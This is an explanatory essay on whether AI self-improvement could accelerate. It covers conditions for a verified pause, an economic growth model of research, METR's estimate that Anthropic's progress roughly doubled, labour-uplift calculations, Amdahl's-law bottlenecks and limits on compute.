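Evidence is of little use if nobody can act on it. According to Favaro and Clark's June essay for Anthropic, a credible pause would require several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

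No system for such verification exists yet. Favaro and Clark cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the computers that run it have many other uses. A company could pause on its own immediately, but Favaro and Clark argue that this would mostly change who is in the lead.

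Scientific American reports a suspicion that companies warn about self-improvement as a business strategy, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl on the big companies' "hype train". Self-interest may explain why a company issues a warning, but it does not show whether the warning is correct. The conditions for a pause would be just as hard to meet if another organisation had proposed them.

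By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for measures short of a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, as well as evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier AI more generally. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could address part of the access problem because they would see the evidence as it appears, but the public would still depend on what they were free to report.

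A regulator that relied on benchmark results to enforce a speed limit on AI research would learn of a violation only after the faster research had taken place. Chan and colleagues suggest earlier signs, such as how a company divides its computing power, how its researchers spend their time, what its AI systems are allowed to do and how often those systems make high-stakes decisions. They recommend that governments create confidential channels for companies to report some of these figures, so that officials can see data that companies hide from competitors. Officials would still have to interpret the data. METR's investigators and Anthropic's own researchers saw the redacted evidence in full, and much of it could still plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

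## Would self-improvement speed itself up?

Each improvement makes the system a better researcher, but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger, slows if the second is stronger, and stays steady if the two cancel out. Even if progress slows, the system can keep improving for years.

### A model of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a standard economic model of research to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company needs half the training compute to reach the same level of ability. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If a company's staff and computers stay the same, the basic version of the model comes down to

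growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>(s − b)</sup>

Here s measures how strongly better AI raises research output. When A doubles, output rises by a factor of 2<sup>s</sup>. The other number, b, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2<sup>b</sup> times as much research as the previous one.

Suppose b is 1, so every doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and the first one takes 12 months. The later ones then take this long:

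| s | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | The loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 48 months | fades |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | holds steady |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | accelerates |

When s is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency raises research output by only 41%, which is not enough to do twice the work in the same time. The software still becomes 32 times as efficient, but that takes more than 11 years. When s is 1.5, each doubling raises output 2.8-fold, and the same gain takes less than three years.

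Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. This is physically impossible, so s would have to fall or b rise along the way, and even a real acceleration could end.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, one follows only if s is greater than b, and a company could automate all of its research without meeting that condition. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms found the same pattern when they left out AI's own contribution.

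Real companies also hire people and buy computers, which can keep progress steady or even speed it up when the self-improvement loop alone would fade. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that s exceeds b.

### Why experiments weaken the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of computing power. Suppose research output depends equally on labour, human and AI together, and on computing for experiments:

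research output ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If doubling A raises labour 2.3-fold, the exponent is 1.2. If research needed only labour, s would also be 1.2, and with b at 1 the loop would accelerate. With an equally capable AI, but with the second input in the formula and no new computers, s is half that, 0.6, and the loop fades.

The drop could be larger. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, more labour adds nothing once all the computing is in use, and s falls to zero. The drop could also be smaller, because more efficient software means some experiments need less computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace the computing used for experiments was inconclusive.

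### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To find out, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition s > b in quantities that companies could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
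2. **The response of research to ability.** This is the proportional rise in effective research effort for each extra point on the index, and nobody has measured it well.
3. **The response of ability to software.** Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1, so the second number, the gain in research productivity per point, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

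The available evidence suggests less than that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff have estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

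This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. One estimate the paper cites puts progress across all AI software at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the required response falls to about 7% per point, and the loop meets it. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, in which case each unit of research yields less and the requirement rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

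The response also seems to be increasing as models improve. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discuss the limits of the calculation in a July note for METR (2026). They call it very loose and a first draft. They list many reasons an acceleration might not last, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

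### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team saw benchmark scores and data on training compute, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. One member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

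METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The data included unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. METR dated each one by the day most employees could start using it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
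| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

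The public record fits either a lasting change in pace or a single jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old pace. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased internal models do not fit the single-jump explanation, which makes a lasting change more likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, a pace of 1.9 would have been roughly 1.2 without AI. But other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

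Most of the METR team accepted the overall estimate. Even a smaller figure would have been surprising a year earlier. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that a broader measure of AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding on whether the loop will sustain itself, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted key evidence, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress.

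We can't tell from a doubled pace which row of the first table applies, because Anthropic's staff and computing were growing throughout, and AI could have given research a large boost even if s is smaller than b. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising without faster growth in staff and computing.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps to calculate the labour uplift, which is how many times faster Anthropic's researchers work with AI than they would without it. She gets a figure of perhaps 10.

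**Software has to provide all of the extra progress.** Models improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If the total rate of progress doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

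**Better software depends on computing for experiments as well as labour.** Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, as in the square-root formula above. Under that assumption, making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra computing requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

**Faster progress uses up ideas faster.** The number of researchers still grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, though she says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

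An uplift of 10 means researchers do ten days of thinking, reading, coding and talking in a single day. Cotra stresses that this is worth much more than a team ten times as large, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends most on the first step, because the second step squares its output. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure that includes all developers, software has to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour about three times. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a simpler calculation by Ryan Greenblatt that combines labour and all computing in one formula, with a weight of 0.55 on labour. With that formula, doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of only about 3.5.

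Cotra's estimate could also be too low, because experiments may matter more than she assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If labour had a weight of one-third instead of a half, doubling the pace of software improvement would take an eightfold uplift instead of a fourfold one.

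Cotra finds support in informal polls of Anthropic's employees in October. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa.

The subtitle of Cotra's post also says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. The three steps are not evidence that it does compound, because they estimate how much AI contributes today, while compounding depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds.

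### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

Anthropic has published three measures of what AI does for its employees, all from the first half of 2026:

| Measure | Result | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May | over 80% | Gaps in attribution probably make this too low |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts quantity, so almost certainly overstates productivity |
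| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March | 4 times, the median of 130 replies | The true figure was probably somewhat lower |

The first figure is weak evidence of faster work. If Claude writes 80% of the code but people spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, they save no time.

Kwa converts the second figure into a labour uplift. If researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, producing eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This holds fairly well whether or not coding can substitute for their other work. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to around 2. Some of the extra code may also be worth less, because researchers would never have bothered to write it by hand. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

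People are poor judges of the third quantity. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still make this error. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up all AI assistance and every technical employee instead worked four hours for each hour that passed, without tiring. The post describes an effect of that size as very unlikely.

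Kwa's figure of 2.5 is for the second quarter, while Cotra's figure of 10 is for the autumn, after Anthropic had built stronger models. Both could be right only if the uplift grew about fourfold in a few months. It seems more likely that one of these figures is far off, or that METR's figure of 2 is somewhat too high.

### Slow steps cap the whole

Amdahl's law gives the limit that the slow parts of research set on the total gain. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone,

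overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

A hypothetical experiment takes 100 hours from idea to result, with 50 hours spent on coding, 20 on choosing and interpreting the experiment, and 30 on the training run.

| What AI speeds up | Hours left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, tenfold | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Coding, without limit | 50 | 2 times |
| Coding and decisions, tenfold | 37 | 2.7 times |
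| Coding and decisions, without limit | 30 | 3.3 times |

An engineer in this example might correctly report coding ten times faster even though results arrived less than twice as fast. Code review is one such bottleneck at Anthropic, and another is that employees now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the mix of work stays the same. In practice, a researcher can start five training runs instead of one and do other work while waiting. Kwa's analysis gives some evidence of this flexibility. Researchers produced eight times as much code, but if the other half of the job strictly limited the value of code, they would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much. The argument is weaker if much of the extra code is barely useful.

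AI can also take over the slow steps, as Claude has begun to do with code review. As people's share of the work shrinks, the limit on the total speed-up rises faster and faster. The limit is 10 times while people still do 10% of the original work at the old speed, and it rises to 100 times when their share falls to 1%. Automating the last human tasks may therefore matter more than automating all the earlier ones, and progress that looks modest for years could jump when AI takes them over. Research judgement, where agents still perform unevenly, may be among the last.

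Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each person could direct ever more work. But by Amdahl's law, if choosing directions makes up 5% of the work and never gets faster, research can speed up at most 20-fold. That would still be an enormous increase, but research would then stop accelerating.

### Limits on computing

Faster researchers soon use up the computing available for experiments. Training compute may be a limit too, because some of the most valuable software improvements seem to work mainly in large models. A company that discovered such methods could not benefit from them without acquiring more computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better software raises a model's ability only up to a level set by training compute.

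Power, money and public opposition could all slow the growth of computing. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

For now, though, computing power is growing quickly. Kwa estimates that it triples each year. Using Greenblatt's weights, if it rose eightfold in two years while the labour uplift reached 3.5, total research input would be about five times as large. AI drives some of the growth in computing power, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more computers. This economic loop could sustain acceleration when software alone could not, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower because companies have to build chips and data centres.

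Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it, but nobody knows how much they would find.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a program can grade the answer. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on several measures, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

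Slow progress in fields like medicine or management may not limit self-improvement at first. It is easy to check whether a change speeds up kernels or training code, so AI could accelerate that part of AI research anyway. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

A narrow acceleration could also stall once little is left to improve. Suppose half the cost of training comes from kernels and half from the way a model learns, and AI can improve only the kernels. Even if AI eliminated the kernels' cost, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would slow until something improved the other half. Many kernels also have limited room for improvement, since one that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. Progress would then come in spurts, each of which might look like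 the start of a lasting acceleration.

Skill on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks, however. An AI that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every kind of task. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on employees' most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged these sessions, and in most of them a person knew what they wanted, so the figure does not show that Claude can choose good research problems.

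### Many copies, few ideas

Once a company has one AI that does research well, it can run thousands of copies, but the copies may think of the same ideas. Suppose 20 agents each try an idea that has a 10% chance of working. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If the agents come up with only four different ideas between them, the chance falls to 34% for the same amount of compute.

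AI agents duplicated each other's work on a small scale in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, where they soon converged on the same few approaches unless people gave each a different direction. In the growth model, this duplication lowers s, because doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the useful work they do.

Keeping an archive of unusual variants, as in open-ended search, serves the same purpose as assigning different directions. Companies could also mix models from several developers. But copies can share blind spots as well as ideas, and giving them different starting points does not remove a habit they all have, such as giving up after a small test.

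Duplication matters less if AI speeds up each line of research instead of adding more lines, which is the kind of uplift Cotra describes. An agent that runs ten experiments one after another in a day can use the first nine results to choose the tenth, but ten agents that each start one experiment at the same time can't use each other's results to choose theirs.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three ways in which this could go.

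In the first scenario, the trend stalls, perhaps because more computing and data don't produce good judgement, or because chips and energy run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since growing budgets could have kept the curve rising while the self-improvement loop weakened.

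In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of AI development, while people set the directions and judge the results. An organisation of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this scenario, in which bottlenecks such as code review limit how fast development goes.

In the third, AI systems design and build their successors, and people mostly oversee and check the work. The pace then depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Anthropic expects the rest of the economy to change more slowly, because even a more intelligent AI can't find out in a week what a drug does over decades.

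These scenarios differ mainly in what people still do, which does not by itself determine whether progress accelerates. The second could bring a large speed-up that levels off at the limit set by human decisions. The third removes that limit, but progress could still slow down if the difficulty of new discoveries grew faster than the systems' ability to make them.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Governments do not require them to publish these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research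 managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If twice the researchers would achieve little without more computing, s is low, and faster AI researchers alone would not keep the loop accelerating.
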